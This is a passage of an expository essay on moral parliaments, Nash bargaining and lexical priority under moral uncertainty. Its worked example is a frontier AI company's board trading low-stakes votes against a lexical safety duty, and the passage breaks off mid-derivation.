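# How a moral parliament bargains with a delegate that will not trade away its top priority

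## The moral parliament and its two delegates

A moral parliament is a model of how to make decisions when unsure which moral view is correct. Each view that a person or organisation finds credible gets delegates in an imaginary assembly, in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the model and developed it with Toby Ord. It works most smoothly when delegates will give up a little of one thing for more of another. But some moral views rank one aim above everything else. Their delegates will not accept any amount of other goods in return for less of that aim, and it is not obvious how the other delegates should deal with them.

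### Choosing under moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral questions. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, introduce it by comparing a person who is unsure what to have for dinner because eating meat might be wrong with one who is unsure what to wear because it might rain. An agent's credence in a moral view is the probability they assign to it being correct. Some philosophers deny that these credences affect what one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their position and the usual reply, which is that people cannot easily find out the true moral principles and have to decide somehow. The moral parliament is a proposal for those who accept this reply.

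The simplest rule for such people, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on the view with the highest credence and ignore the rest. Under this rule, a company with credence 0.8 in its obligations to investors and 0.2 in a duty not to endanger the public would ignore the duty. The rule also depends on how finely one divides the views. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten variants, and 10% in ethical egoism. Egoism has more credence than any single variant (10% against 9%), so the person must act selfishly even when doing so is wrong according to all ten variants. Johan Gustafsson, who had defended the rule in print, rejected it in 2022 because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it can lead an agent to make a series of choices that is worse in expectation than an available alternative on every view the agent finds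 credible.

The main rival to My Favourite Theory copies the standard treatment of ordinary risk. For each moral view, the agent writes down how choiceworthy every option is, meaning how strong the moral reasons for it are if that view is correct. The agent then multiplies each figure by the credence in the view, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total. That total is the option's expected choiceworthiness:

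EC(A) = p₁c₁(A) + p₂c₂(A) + …

where p₁ is the credence in the first view and c₁(A) is how choiceworthy option A is on that view. Stakes now matter as well as credence, so a 49% chance of committing an atrocity can outweigh a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong. The trouble is that the sum needs a common scale. Suppose an agent divides credence equally between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent, and can save five people by killing one. The answer turns on whether breaking the ban is worse than four extra deaths, and philosophers have no agreed way of making that comparison.

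Even with a common scale, the sum can let a view with tiny credence control a decision because it claims enormous stakes, a problem called fanaticism. Newberry and Ord give the example of a view on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. Someone with a credence of one in ten thousand in that view would have to treat a drive that kills ten thousand insects as morally equivalent to killing one person for certain. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) traces the problem to expected value theory, the rule for ordinary risk that expected choiceworthiness is modeled on.

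### How the parliament decides

Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliament in a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, as a way around these difficulties. Each moral view gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. In Bostrom's example, a person with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might give some income to research on existential risk while living selfishly in every other respect.

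He added what he called an extra trick. The delegates act as if the vote were a lottery, in which an action's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact the action with the most votes always wins, but the delegates do not know this. Without the trick, a bloc with 51% of the seats could ignore everyone else.

Bostrom called the parliament a kind of metaphor and thought it only roughly right. In a later comment, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he said that the delegates should not use blackmail, though he had no full account of what that rules out. He also admitted that he had not said who sets the agenda. Both gaps matter a lot once one of the delegates refuses to trade.

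In the simplest version of the procedure Newberry and Ord describe, each percentage point of credence in a moral theory gives it one seat in a parliament of 100. Before each vote, delegates negotiate. They may trade votes on different motions, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then casts one vote on each motion. The parliament uses proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If 80 delegates vote for a launch and 20 for a delay, the delay has a one-in-five chance of winning.

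A majority that faces such a lottery has a reason to bargain with even a small minority, because the draw might pick any ballot it cannot win over. The authors expect the majority to offer real concessions until the urn holds no ballot for an option it badly wants to avoid. But an actual lottery would occasionally pick an option that almost everyone rejected. So they keep Bostrom's device, in which the delegates negotiate and vote as if a proportional lottery will decide, and the option with the most votes then wins. Members of a real parliament would soon see through this, but the delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, so the theorist can stipulate that they never find out.

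The worked example in the same paper includes uncompromising delegates. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals does, and 20% in an absolute prohibition on eating pork. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle on the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but nobody strongly objects to it, whereas 60 of the 100 delegates oppose the pie and the ten for all animals oppose the clams. The 20 delegates for the prohibition get everything they insist on, but their demand is easy to meet because two of the three dishes satisfy it completely and 40 other delegates also oppose the pie. The example doesn't cover a case in which the 20 delegates have no allies and the other 80 must give something up to meet their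 demand.

The parliament guards against fanaticism by allocating seats according to credence alone. A view cannot gain overall influence by treating more and more decisions as momentous. It can only choose where to use the influence it has, which requires more than one decision. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread gave the example of a parliament that meets only once, to choose between A and B. One view holds that A is vastly worse than B, and another, which is a little more credible, holds that A is very slightly better. A wins because the minority has nothing to offer in exchange for votes.

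Bundling decisions together gives the minority something to trade with, but it adds complexity. Newberry and Ord describe the choice of how much to bundle as a dilemma. If the parliament takes narrow questions one at a time, it can produce a sequence of decisions that every delegate would have swapped for a different sequence. Settling a whole lifetime of decisions at once avoids this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend using common sense to choose how much to bundle.

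They also concede that the parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when three equal groups of delegates rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB. This does not happen with two delegates who hold unequal numbers of seats, since the one with more seats wins every straight vote between two options.

### Lexical priority

The word "lexical" refers to the ordering of words in a dictionary. Words are sorted by their first letter, and the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A teaching note, Pomona College's *The Argument for Rawls's Principles*, gives the example of "ABC", which comes before "BBBCCC" however many Bs and Cs the longer string contains. A medal table that ranks countries by gold works the same way. A country with only one gold medal ranks above a country with thirty silvers but no gold, because silver counts only between countries with the same number of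 golds.

In ethics, lexical priority is a ranking in which any gain on the first value outweighs every possible gain on the later ones. Each option can be written as a pair (a, b), where a is its score on the first value and b is its score on everything else. Then (a₁, b₁) ranks above (a₂, b₂) if a₁ is greater than a₂, or if a₁ equals a₂ and b₁ is greater than b₂. The definition sets no rate of exchange between a and b. The delegate's second-tier preferences, represented by b, matter to it only when options tie on its first priority.

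Whether those second-tier preferences ever affect the delegate's choices depends on what its top priority is. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, places equal basic liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic inequality. He noticed that such an ordering works only if the earlier principles set definite requirements that a society can fulfil, because otherwise the later ones never come into play. Equal liberty can go first because a society can, he supposes, achieve it. If the principle of utility went first, the later principles would never apply, since there is always more utility to be had. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, explains the philosopher Joseph Raz's terms for this distinction. One can meet a satiable principle completely, whereas one can always satisfy an insatiable principle to a higher degree.

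A duty not to endanger the public can be satiable or insatiable. "Keep the chance of a disaster below a stated limit" is satiable. Once the company is under the limit, the delegate for this duty turns to its second-tier preferences and negotiates normally. "Always take the option with less risk" is insatiable in practice. Its delegate will keep asking for another month of testing or another restriction on access, because either would nearly always reduce the risk further.

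The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses difficulties with both forms in connection with absolute moral constraints. Taken literally, the insatiable form requires an agent to minimise the chance of a violation, whatever else it must give up. Yet almost everything people do carries some small chance of killing someone, and driving a friend to the airport is still permissible. The satiable form needs a numerical limit, and it is hard to justify 0.1% over 0.2% on principle. Risks also add up. If the limit is 0.1%, two independent product releases with a risk of 0.08% each both pass, but taken as one decision they carry a risk of about 0.16% and fail. Whether a company meets its duty could then depend on how it divides up its decisions.

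### The running case

Consider a company that builds the most advanced AI systems. Its board gives credence p = 0.2 to the view that the company's first duty is to avoid endangering the public, and 0.8 to the view that it should honour its obligations to investors and customers. In a parliament of 100 members, the first view gets 20 seats and the second gets 80. The members of each bloc agree, so we can treat each bloc as a single delegate. The non-endangerment delegate has lexical priorities and ranks options first by how little they endanger the public. The commercial delegate weighs different goods against each other.

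The two must settle a safety level, s, which measures how much of the non-endangerment delegate's demand the company meets, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). It covers how long to delay a launch, whom to allow access, and how much to spend on containment, that is, on keeping a system within the bounds its operators set. On the same agenda are several low-stakes issues, such as pricing or the choice of which markets to enter first. They carry a share w of the commercial delegate's total value. If x is that delegate's success on them, also from 0 to 1, its utility is

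u = wx + (1 − w)(1 − s).

Suppose w is 0.6 and the commercial delegate gets its way on every low-stakes issue, so that x = 1. At a safety level of 0.2, its utility is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92. Raising s to 0.5 lowers its utility by 0.12, to 0.80. With w at 0.1, the same rise in s lowers its utility by 0.27, because nearly everything the delegate values then depends on the launch itself.

All these numbers are illustrative, and the formula is a simplification. It treats the last month of delay as exactly as bad as the first. It also gives the commercial delegate no commercial reason to care about safety, although a disaster would presumably ruin the investors too. And it treats a half-met demand as better than an unmet one, which is natural for a delegate that always wants less risk but less so for one that wants risk under a limit. Raz's lifeguard example, as Edward recounts it, gives some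 support to that last assumption. The lifeguard has reason to save all five swimmers but can reach only the three on one side or the two on the other. He should go to the three, because that comes closer to complying fully with his reason to save all five.

The non-endangerment delegate does not care about x, except perhaps to break a tie between two deals with the same s. It can give way on every low-stakes issue without sacrificing its first priority, but no offer on those issues will persuade it to accept a lower s than it could otherwise get.

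The natural benchmark for the safety level s that the non-endangerment delegate obtains is its credence, p. If the delegates struck no deal and a real lottery decided the matter, s would be 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, an average of 0.2, which is p. A safety level above p is therefore a disproportionate concession. A safety level of 0 is also quite possible, because the lottery turns out to be a fiction and 80 votes beat 20 when the ballots are counted. The non-endangerment delegate therefore has to win any concessions in the negotiation beforehand. Theorists often predict the outcome of such negotiations with the Nash solution, a formula that multiplies the two sides' gains together, but it is hard to define a gain for a delegate with no rate of exchange. The question is under what conditions the bargain gives the non-endangerment delegate a safety level s greater than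 p.

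## Nash bargaining and the problem of representing a lexical ranking

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, delegates negotiate before they vote, but the rules don't determine which of many possible deals they will reach. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) settles this by replacing the vote with a formula from economics, which calculates the bargain from how much each moral view stands to gain. This model lets us calculate a safety level s for a given credence p, but it needs a utility function for every delegate, and no utility function can represent a lexical ranking.

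In their 2019 draft, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively concluded that expected choiceworthiness was preferable to bargaining. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### The formula

The players in the model are the moral views in which the agent has some credence. Each view has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which gives every option a number for how good it is on that view and reflects how the view ranks gambles as well as certainties. The worst option has a utility of 0 and the best has a utility of 1. The utility of any option in between is the probability q at which the view is indifferent between having that option for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best option with probability q and the worst otherwise. If the commercial delegate is indifferent between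 a three-month delay and a coin toss between no delay and a six-month one, the three-month delay has a utility of 0.5.

The available options include every lottery over the basic ones. This makes the set of options convex, which means that if two combinations of utilities are attainable, so is every combination on the straight line between them. The last part of the bargaining problem is the disagreement point, d, which is what each view gets if bargaining fails. An option is a possible agreement only if it leaves no view worse off than at d.

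For each possible agreement, take each view's gain over d, raise it to the power of the agent's credence in that view, and multiply the results:

(u₁(A) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(A) − d₂)^p₂ × …

The Nash solution is the option A that maximizes this product or, equivalently, the credence-weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. Proportional changes in a delegate's gain are therefore what matter. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 counts for as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, so the formula tends to avoid options that leave any delegate with almost nothing.

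Using credences as exponents also solves the problem that My Favourite Theory had with finely divided views. Suppose the board splits its credence of 0.2 in non-endangerment between two identical versions of the view, at 0.1 each. The product then includes the same gain raised to the power 0.1 twice, which equals that gain raised to the power 0.2.

John Nash, the mathematician who devised the formula, proved in 1950 that when the players have equal weight it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

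- The solution is efficient, so no other option is better for one player without being worse for another.
- Players in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the scale of a player's utility function makes no difference.
- Removing options other than the solution makes no difference, as long as the disagreement point stays where it is.

Unequal credences put the players in unequal positions, so the version for moral uncertainty gives up the second condition and keeps the others.

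The fourth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, has critics. Suppose the parliament would settle on a safety level of 0.2, and the company then discovers that it cannot achieve anything above 0.5. If the disagreement point is fixed, the condition requires the deal to stay at 0.2. One might instead expect the non-endangerment delegate to get less, because the most it could get has fallen. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt trace this objection to the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, and accept that the condition is open to dispute. A rival formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, replaces it with another condition.

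Another argument for the Nash solution doesn't rest on these conditions. Greaves notes in the slides for a talk, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, that the solution is the unique equilibrium of several plausible bargaining procedures. So even someone who rejects one of Nash's conditions might expect rational negotiators to reach his solution.

### Choosing a disagreement point

When two companies negotiate, what each will do if the talks fail usually determines the disagreement point. Moral views do not literally negotiate, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think no such fact determines it in a moral parliament. They say the theorist should choose it by whether the resulting model gives sensible advice. The choice matters because a delegate with little to gain from an agreement is in a stronger bargaining position.

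They suggest several candidates. One, which they call the anti-utopia point, gives each view the lowest utility it could get from any available option. This point need not correspond to anything the agent could do. In the running case, it combines the worst outcome for safety with the worst outcome for the launch, and no policy produces both. A variant uses each view's lowest utility among efficient options only.

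Another candidate is the random dictator. A lottery picks one view, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and the agent does whatever that view ranks highest. The remaining candidate is an outside default that does not depend on the delegates' utilities, such as doing nothing or doing whatever would be best if morality were set aside.

The table shows where these points lie when safety is the only issue. The non-endangerment delegate's utility is s and the commercial delegate's is 1 − s.

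| Disagreement point | Non-endangerment delegate | Commercial delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, all options | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case, efficient options only | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictator | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Outside default: no launch | 1 | 0 |
| Outside default: immediate launch | 0 | 1 |

Raising s always hurts one delegate and helps the other, so every safety level is efficient and the two worst cases coincide here. They can differ when someone adds a pointless option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine a philanthropist who divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. He is choosing between cash transfers, leaflets promoting veganism and a scheme to eradicate a disease. Then he receives a fourth application, for a project to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. Neither view ranks it above any of the other three,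 so it should make no difference.

But the rat experiment does make a difference if the disagreement point is the worst case over all options. It lowers the all-species view's worst case from 10 to −50 on the paper's scale. With equal credences, the paper's figures imply that the Nash solution is the eradication scheme before the application for the rat experiment arrives and cash transfers afterwards. Cash transfers are the efficient option that the all-species view likes least. That view now bargains weakly because it has so much to gain from any agreement. Restricting the worst case to efficient options prevents this, which is the paper's reason for preferring the restricted version.

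### Safety as the only issue

Proposition 1, the simplest result in the paper, covers two views that disagree about two basic options. If the disagreement point is the worst case, the Nash solution is the random dictator. To see why, consider a lottery that gives the first view's favourite option probability λ. The first view gains λ times its maximum gain, and the second gains 1 − λ times its own maximum. The Nash product is largest when λ equals the first view's credence.

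The same reasoning settles the running case if the parliament considers safety alone. With both worst cases at 0, the Nash solution maximises

s^p × (1 − s)^(1 − p).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), so s = p. With a credence of 0.2, the non-endangerment delegate gets a safety level of 0.2.

We can check this with a small change. At s = 0.2, an extra 0.01 of safety raises the non-endangerment delegate's gain by 5%, which counts for 1% after weighting by its credence of 0.2. It lowers the commercial delegate's gain from 0.80 to 0.79, a fall of 1.25%, which also counts for 1% after weighting by 0.8, so the two effects cancel. The extra safety would add more than it took away at any lower s, and less at any higher s.

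Proposition 1 does not account for how much is at stake on each view. Greaves gives the example of someone with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and very slightly better than not eating it, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability. She uses the random dictator as the disagreement point, but the worst case gives the same answer here. The formula also treats a lottery as equivalent to a sure compromise with the same expected utilities. If the company drew lots, with a one-in-five chance of meeting the safety demand in full, the formula would rate that the same as meeting a fifth of the demand for certain.

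The result s = p also depends on the assumption that the commercial delegate loses the same amount of utility for each extra unit of safety. The equivalent assumption fails in Example 4 of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, which has three basic options, A, B and C, and two views. The utilities are (1, 0) for A, (0.7, 0.7) for B and (0, 1) for C, and the disagreement point is (0, 0). Neither view ranks B highest, but if the credence in the first view is between 0.3 and 0.7, the Nash solution is to choose B for certain.

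Suppose option B is a launch plan that delivers 70% of the safety for 30% of the commercial cost, perhaps because a few weeks of testing would catch the most dangerous faults. At a credence of 0.2, which is below the range in which B wins outright, the solution is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of an immediate launch. This gives the non-endangerment delegate an expected safety level of about 0.47, more than double its credence, and leaves the commercial delegate with 0.8. So a disproportionate concession is possible even on a single issue, provided that some of the safety has a proportionally small commercial cost. The concession doesn't depend on the delegate's lexical priorities, since a delegate that merely had utility s would get the same deal.

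### Claiming that safety matters more

Under expected choiceworthiness, the non-endangerment delegate could improve its position by insisting that far more is at stake. Multiplying its utility by k makes the expected choiceworthiness of a safety level s equal to 0.2ks + 0.8(1 − s). Once k is greater than 4, the best choice is s = 1, which gives the delegate everything it asks for even though its view has only a fifth of the credence.

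The same claim has no effect on the Nash solution. Multiplying a delegate's utility by a million also multiplies its utility at the disagreement point by a million, so its gain from every option is a million times larger. The product uses that gain raised to the power 0.2, so it becomes about 16 times larger for every option, and the same option still has the largest product. Adding a constant to the delegate's utility also changes nothing, because the constant cancels out when we subtract the utility at the disagreement point.

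A delegate can also claim that safety is much more important than the other things it cares about, which changes the shape of its utility function and not just its scale. This can matter when the parliament bundles several issues together, because it affects which trades the delegate will accept, but it makes no difference when safety is the only issue, since the delegate has nothing to weigh against it. Lexical priority is the extreme version of this claim, because any weight we put on safety would be too small for the delegate.

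### Why a lexical ranking has no utility function

A view has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function only if its ranking of lotteries satisfies certain axioms. The ranking must compare any two lotteries, and it must not form cycles. If it places one lottery above another, it must keep that order after we mix both with the same third lottery in the same proportions. A lexical ranking can satisfy these three axioms, but it violates a fourth, continuity, which requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

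Write each option as a pair again, safety first, with both numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Consider three options:

- A = (0.21, 0), slightly more safety and nothing else
- B = (0.20, 1), less safety, with everything else as the delegate would like it
- C = (0.20, 0), less safety and nothing else

The non-endangerment delegate ranks A above B because A is safer. It ranks B above C because they are equally safe and B is better in every other respect. A lottery that gives A with probability q and C with probability 1 − q has an expected safety level of 0.20 + 0.01q. If q is greater than zero, even one in a billion, this exceeds B's 0.20, and the delegate prefers the lottery. If q is zero, the lottery is simply C, and the delegate prefers B, so no value of q makes the lottery exactly as good as B.

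The procedure for constructing utilities therefore fails, because it defines the utility of B as the probability at which the delegate is indifferent, and no such probability exists. The proof assumes only that the delegate prefers a chance of more safety, with no risk of less, to no chance at all. It does not require the delegate to rank lotteries by their expected safety.

The difficulty arises even without lotteries. Suppose we only need numbers that rank the sure options correctly, where the safety level s can take any value from 0 to 1. For each s, the number for (s, 1) must exceed the number for (s, 0), which leaves a gap between them. The gaps for different safety levels cannot overlap, because every option at the higher level must rank above every option at the lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a rational number that no other gap contains. But there are more safety levels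 between 0 and 1 than there are rational numbers, so no such set of numbers exists.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume throughout that every moral view satisfies the axioms. They admit that this is awkward, since people may well have some credence in views that don't, but they don't know how to avoid the assumption. Expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation, so a lexical delegate is no reason to prefer one model to the other.

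One response is that a view that violates the axioms is irrational, so the board should have no credence in it. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* considers this proposal and a weaker one, on which the board may have the credence but must ignore it when making decisions. Either would remove the non-endangerment delegate's 20 seats before the bargaining began. Tarsney grants that someone might develop a plausible version of the stronger proposal, but philosophers have long argued about these axioms, and he thinks that doubting them is hardly proof of irrationality.

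### Four ways to repair the model

The simplest fix is to keep only the delegate's first priority, so that its utility is just s. This satisfies every axiom, and the calculation that gave s = p already relied on it. But the delegate's second-tier preferences then have no effect. If two launch plans are equally safe and equally profitable, but the delegate thinks one treats customers more honestly, the formula scores them equally.

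Dropping second-tier preferences also makes the random dictator ambiguous. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it is well defined only if, whenever a view has several favourite options, all the other views are indifferent between them. A delegate with utility s is indifferent between all plans with s = 1, whatever happens on pricing or markets. If the low-stakes issues account for 60% of the commercial delegate's value, those plans could be worth anything from 0 to 0.6 to the commercial delegate.

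Decisions that do not involve safety raise a further problem. Greaves notes that the Nash approach gives almost no guidance once an agent has any credence in a view on which all outcomes are equally good. That view's gain is always zero, so the product of the gains is zero for every option. A delegate with utility s is in this position when the company decides on pricing alone. The company would have to leave the delegate out of the decision or decide pricing and safety together.

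If the duty is satiable, keeping only the first priority has the stranger consequence that the company should hold a lottery. Suppose the delegate wants the risk to be below a fixed limit and sees no value in partial progress, so its utility is 1 if the company meets the limit and 0 otherwise. By Proposition 1, the company should then meet the limit with a probability of 0.2.

We could bring the second-tier preferences back by giving them a small weight and letting it shrink to zero. Let b be how well an option does on these preferences, and let the delegate's utility be s + 0.001b. This puts A, B and C in the right order, with utilities of 0.21, 0.201 and 0.20. But it makes the delegate indifferent between B and a lottery with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, when a truly lexical delegate would much prefer the lottery. The delegate would also give up 0.0005 of safety to get everything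 else it wants. A smaller weight reduces these errors but can't eliminate them, because any positive weight sets a rate of exchange between safety and the other preferences.

A shrinking weight also has an odd effect when the company decides on pricing alone. Suppose the non-endangerment delegate has a second-tier preference for low prices and the commercial delegate wants high ones. The weight of 0.001 then applies to the non-endangerment delegate's whole gain, so it only changes the scale and doesn't affect the result. The delegate gets 0.2 of what it wants on pricing, and would get the same with a weight of a millionth or a billionth. A delegate that hardly cares about prices therefore still has its full share of influence over them. At a weight of exactly zero, the formula does not determine a result.

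We could avoid a rate of exchange by keeping the delegate's utility as a pair of numbers and comparing pairs one tier at a time. The Nash formula does not apply directly, because there is no standard way to multiply a pair by the commercial delegate's single number, but we could use it in rounds. The first round uses s as the delegate's utility. If several deals tie, the next round compares them using b instead. When the decision affects safety, the first round normally fixes both s and the commercial delegate's utility, so b only decides between deals that the commercial delegate values equally. When the decision is about pricing alone, every deal ties in the first round, and the next round gives the delegate 0.2 of what it wants. This procedure respects the lexical ranking, but Nash's proof no longer supports it, because the proof assumes that each player's utility is a single number.

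The most drastic fix is to discard all the numbers and keep only each delegate's ranking of the options. The commercial delegate then wins every vote between two safety levels, and the company ends up at s = 0. The Borda count gives each option one point for every option ranked below it and subtracts one for every option ranked above it. When these scores are weighted by credence, s = 0 still gets the highest total. Discarding the numbers also loses more information than lexical priority requires, because the non-endangerment delegate can say that one plan is twice as safe as another and lacks only a rate of exchange between safety and everything else.

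### Combining views with different structures

The lexical delegate is an instance of what Tarsney calls the problem of structural diversity. Some moral views assign amounts of value, some only rank options, and others just divide them into permissible and impermissible. The possibilities he lists include views with several values in lexical order. He compares three general strategies for combining views that differ in structure.

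Structural enrichment adds information to the sparser views until all of them have the same structure. For example, giving second-tier preferences a small weight supplies a rate of exchange that the view itself lacks. Tarsney objects that the added information is made up, and that any particular way of making it up is hard to justify. He considers the best-developed version, proposed by the philosopher William MacAskill, which turns rankings into Borda scores and then rescales them so that every view's scores have the same spread. Tarsney imagines ten views and a million options, only a hundred of which are serious candidates. Nine of the views rank the hopeless options in fine detail, while the tenth is indifferent between them. MacAskill's method then selects the tenth view's top-ranked option, even if that view has a credence of only 1%. Tarsney also doubts that anyone could find a general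 way to enrich views with more than one dimension of value.

Structural depletion ignores everything except the structure that all the views share. Voting on rankings alone is one form of it. Tarsney's main complaint is that it can lead to a series of decisions that every view considers worse than another available series. He describes three decisions and three equally credible views. In each decision, one option gives two of the views a gain of 1, and the other gives the remaining view a gain of 10. A different view has the large stake each time. Siding with the majority in all three decisions gives each view a total of 2, when each could have had 10. Delegates who could trade across the three decisions would avoid this outcome.

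Multi-stage aggregation first combines views that share a structure, using the best rule for that structure. It then combines the results using only what all the views have in common. Tarsney tentatively favours this strategy. Its worst known defect is that raising the agent's credence in a view can cause the agent to abandon that view's top-ranked option. He argues that every plausible form of the other strategies has the same defect.

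In the running case, however, multi-stage aggregation does no better for the non-endangerment delegate than a plain vote. There is only one view of each kind, so the first stage has nothing to combine. The last stage uses only which options each side permits or how it ranks them, so the commercial delegate's favourite wins and the safety level is again 0. The delegates can't trade because the procedure discards the information about how much each cares about different issues.

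Setting the non-endangerment delegate's utility equal to s keeps that information for the commercial delegate. It also loses little for the non-endangerment delegate, as long as the parliament settles the low-stakes issues together with safety, because the omitted second-tier preferences would then only break ties.

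## The case for trading low-stakes votes for safety

When Bostrom proposed the moral parliament, he remarked that a fairly weak theory can still get its way on the issues it considers extremely important by sacrificing its influence on issues that matter more to the other theories. This is the best argument for giving the non-endangerment delegate a higher safety level than its credence would suggest. The commercial delegate wants to win on pricing and market entry. The non-endangerment delegate hardly cares about either, so it can concede both in return for a safer launch.

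Ordinary delegates can make such trades too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine that Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. She has some credence in a utilitarianism that slightly favours the killing and strongly favours preventing extinction, and some in a commonsense morality that slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing. If she settles both choices together, the Nash solution is to let the two die and fund extinction prevention, which gives each view its preferred option on the choice where its preference is stronger. The package scores 9 under each view, on a scale from −10 to 10. The example assumes equal credences, but if the disagreement point is the worst case among efficient options, the package remains the solution for any credence in utilitarianism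 between 5% and 95%.

A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread worked through a similar case, using the lottery held without a deal as the disagreement point. One view has a credence of two-thirds and cares twice as much about the first of two issues as about the second. The other has a credence of one-third and cares twice as much about the second issue. Without a deal, the smaller view has a one-third chance of winning the second issue. In the Nash solution, it gives up the first issue completely and its chance of winning the second rises to three-quarters.

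Another contributor to the thread pointed out that a faction with an extreme opinion about one issue can express it only by being more willing to trade other things away. The non-endangerment delegate would go furthest, trading every other vote it has for any gain in safety.

### What the low-stakes votes are worth

Under proportional chances voting, we can calculate what a small bloc's ballots are worth. Suppose that without a deal the non-endangerment delegate casts its 20 ballots against the commercial delegate on every issue (on pricing, only its second-tier preferences could give it a reason to do so). The commercial delegate then expects x = 0.8 on the low-stakes issues and s = 0.2 on safety, for a utility of 0.8, or 1 − p.

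If the non-endangerment delegate gives up its low-stakes ballots, x rises from 1 − p to 1. That is worth p × w to the commercial delegate. Each unit of safety costs it 1 − w, so it can afford to raise s by pw/(1 − w) before it is worse off than it would be without a deal. The highest safety level it would accept is therefore

p + pw/(1 − w) = p/(1 − w).

Any deal with s between p and p/(1 − w) benefits both delegates. In the running example, with w at 0.6, the low-stakes ballots are worth 0.12 to the commercial delegate, and each unit of safety lowers its utility by 0.4. It would therefore accept an increase in s of up to 0.3, from 0.2 to 0.5. If they settle halfway, at 0.35, the commercial delegate's utility rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

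One extra ballot on every low-stakes issue raises the commercial delegate's expected utility by 0.006, and one ballot on safety is worth 0.004 to it. It would therefore trade up to 1.5 safety ballots for a set of low-stakes ballots, one on each issue. The non-endangerment delegate has 20 such sets to trade, so it could get up to 30 safety ballots in addition to the 20 it already has.

The table gives the ceiling, p/(1 − w), for several values of p and w.

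| Share of the commercial delegate's value on low-stakes issues (w) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a credence of 0.2, the delegate can double its safety level when w is 0.5 and get everything it wants when w is 0.8. When w is 0.1, it has almost nothing to trade. Bostrom thought the model would have a similar limit, letting a minority view pursue unusual strategies as long as they did not infringe too much on what is centrally important to other major theories. Investors in a frontier AI company may well consider a launch date centrally important, in which case w is small and the trade achieves little.

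Lexical priority makes the safety delegate willing to concede the low-stakes issues for any gain in safety, however small. A delegate that instead places a share v of its value on safety and the rest on the low-stakes issues needs a larger gain. Without a deal, it expects to get a fraction p of what it wants on both, for a utility of p. If it concedes the low-stakes issues for a safety level s, its utility is v × s, so it needs s to be above p/v. The commercial delegate will not accept s above p/(1 − w). They can agree only if v is greater than 1 − w, so the safety delegate must place a larger share of its value on safety than the commercial delegate places on the launch. With p at 0.2, w at 0.6 and v at 0.8, they can agree on any safety level between 0.25 and 0.5. With v at 0.4, no safety level would benefit both.

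The non-endangerment delegate behaves as if v were 1, so a deal is possible whenever w is above zero. It would also accept a safety level of 0.201, which might tempt the other side to offer no more.

Whatever terms the delegates agree on, the deal needs to be a launch plan that both vote for. Suppose the commercial delegate instead hands over 20 of its 80 safety ballots, leaving 40 for full safety and 60 for none. The delegates would value this at an expected safety level of 0.4 because they believe a ballot will be drawn at random. In fact the majority wins, so s is 0. A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* thread noticed that if an issue has only two options and nobody can introduce a compromise, a small minority never gets its way, however much it cares, though it doesn't know this. A single plan with a launch date, an access list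 and a containment budget that together amount to s = 0.4 would get all 100 votes.

### Where in the range they settle

Many deals benefit both delegates, and the Nash solution picks one of them once we choose a disagreement point. Take the worst case over all options. The non-endangerment delegate's worst case is s = 0. The commercial delegate's worst case is to lose on everything, with x = 0 and s = 1, and its utility is then 0. Giving way on the low-stakes issues costs the non-endangerment delegate nothing, so x = 1 in the solution. The commercial delegate's utility is then 1 − (1 − w)s, and the product to maximise is

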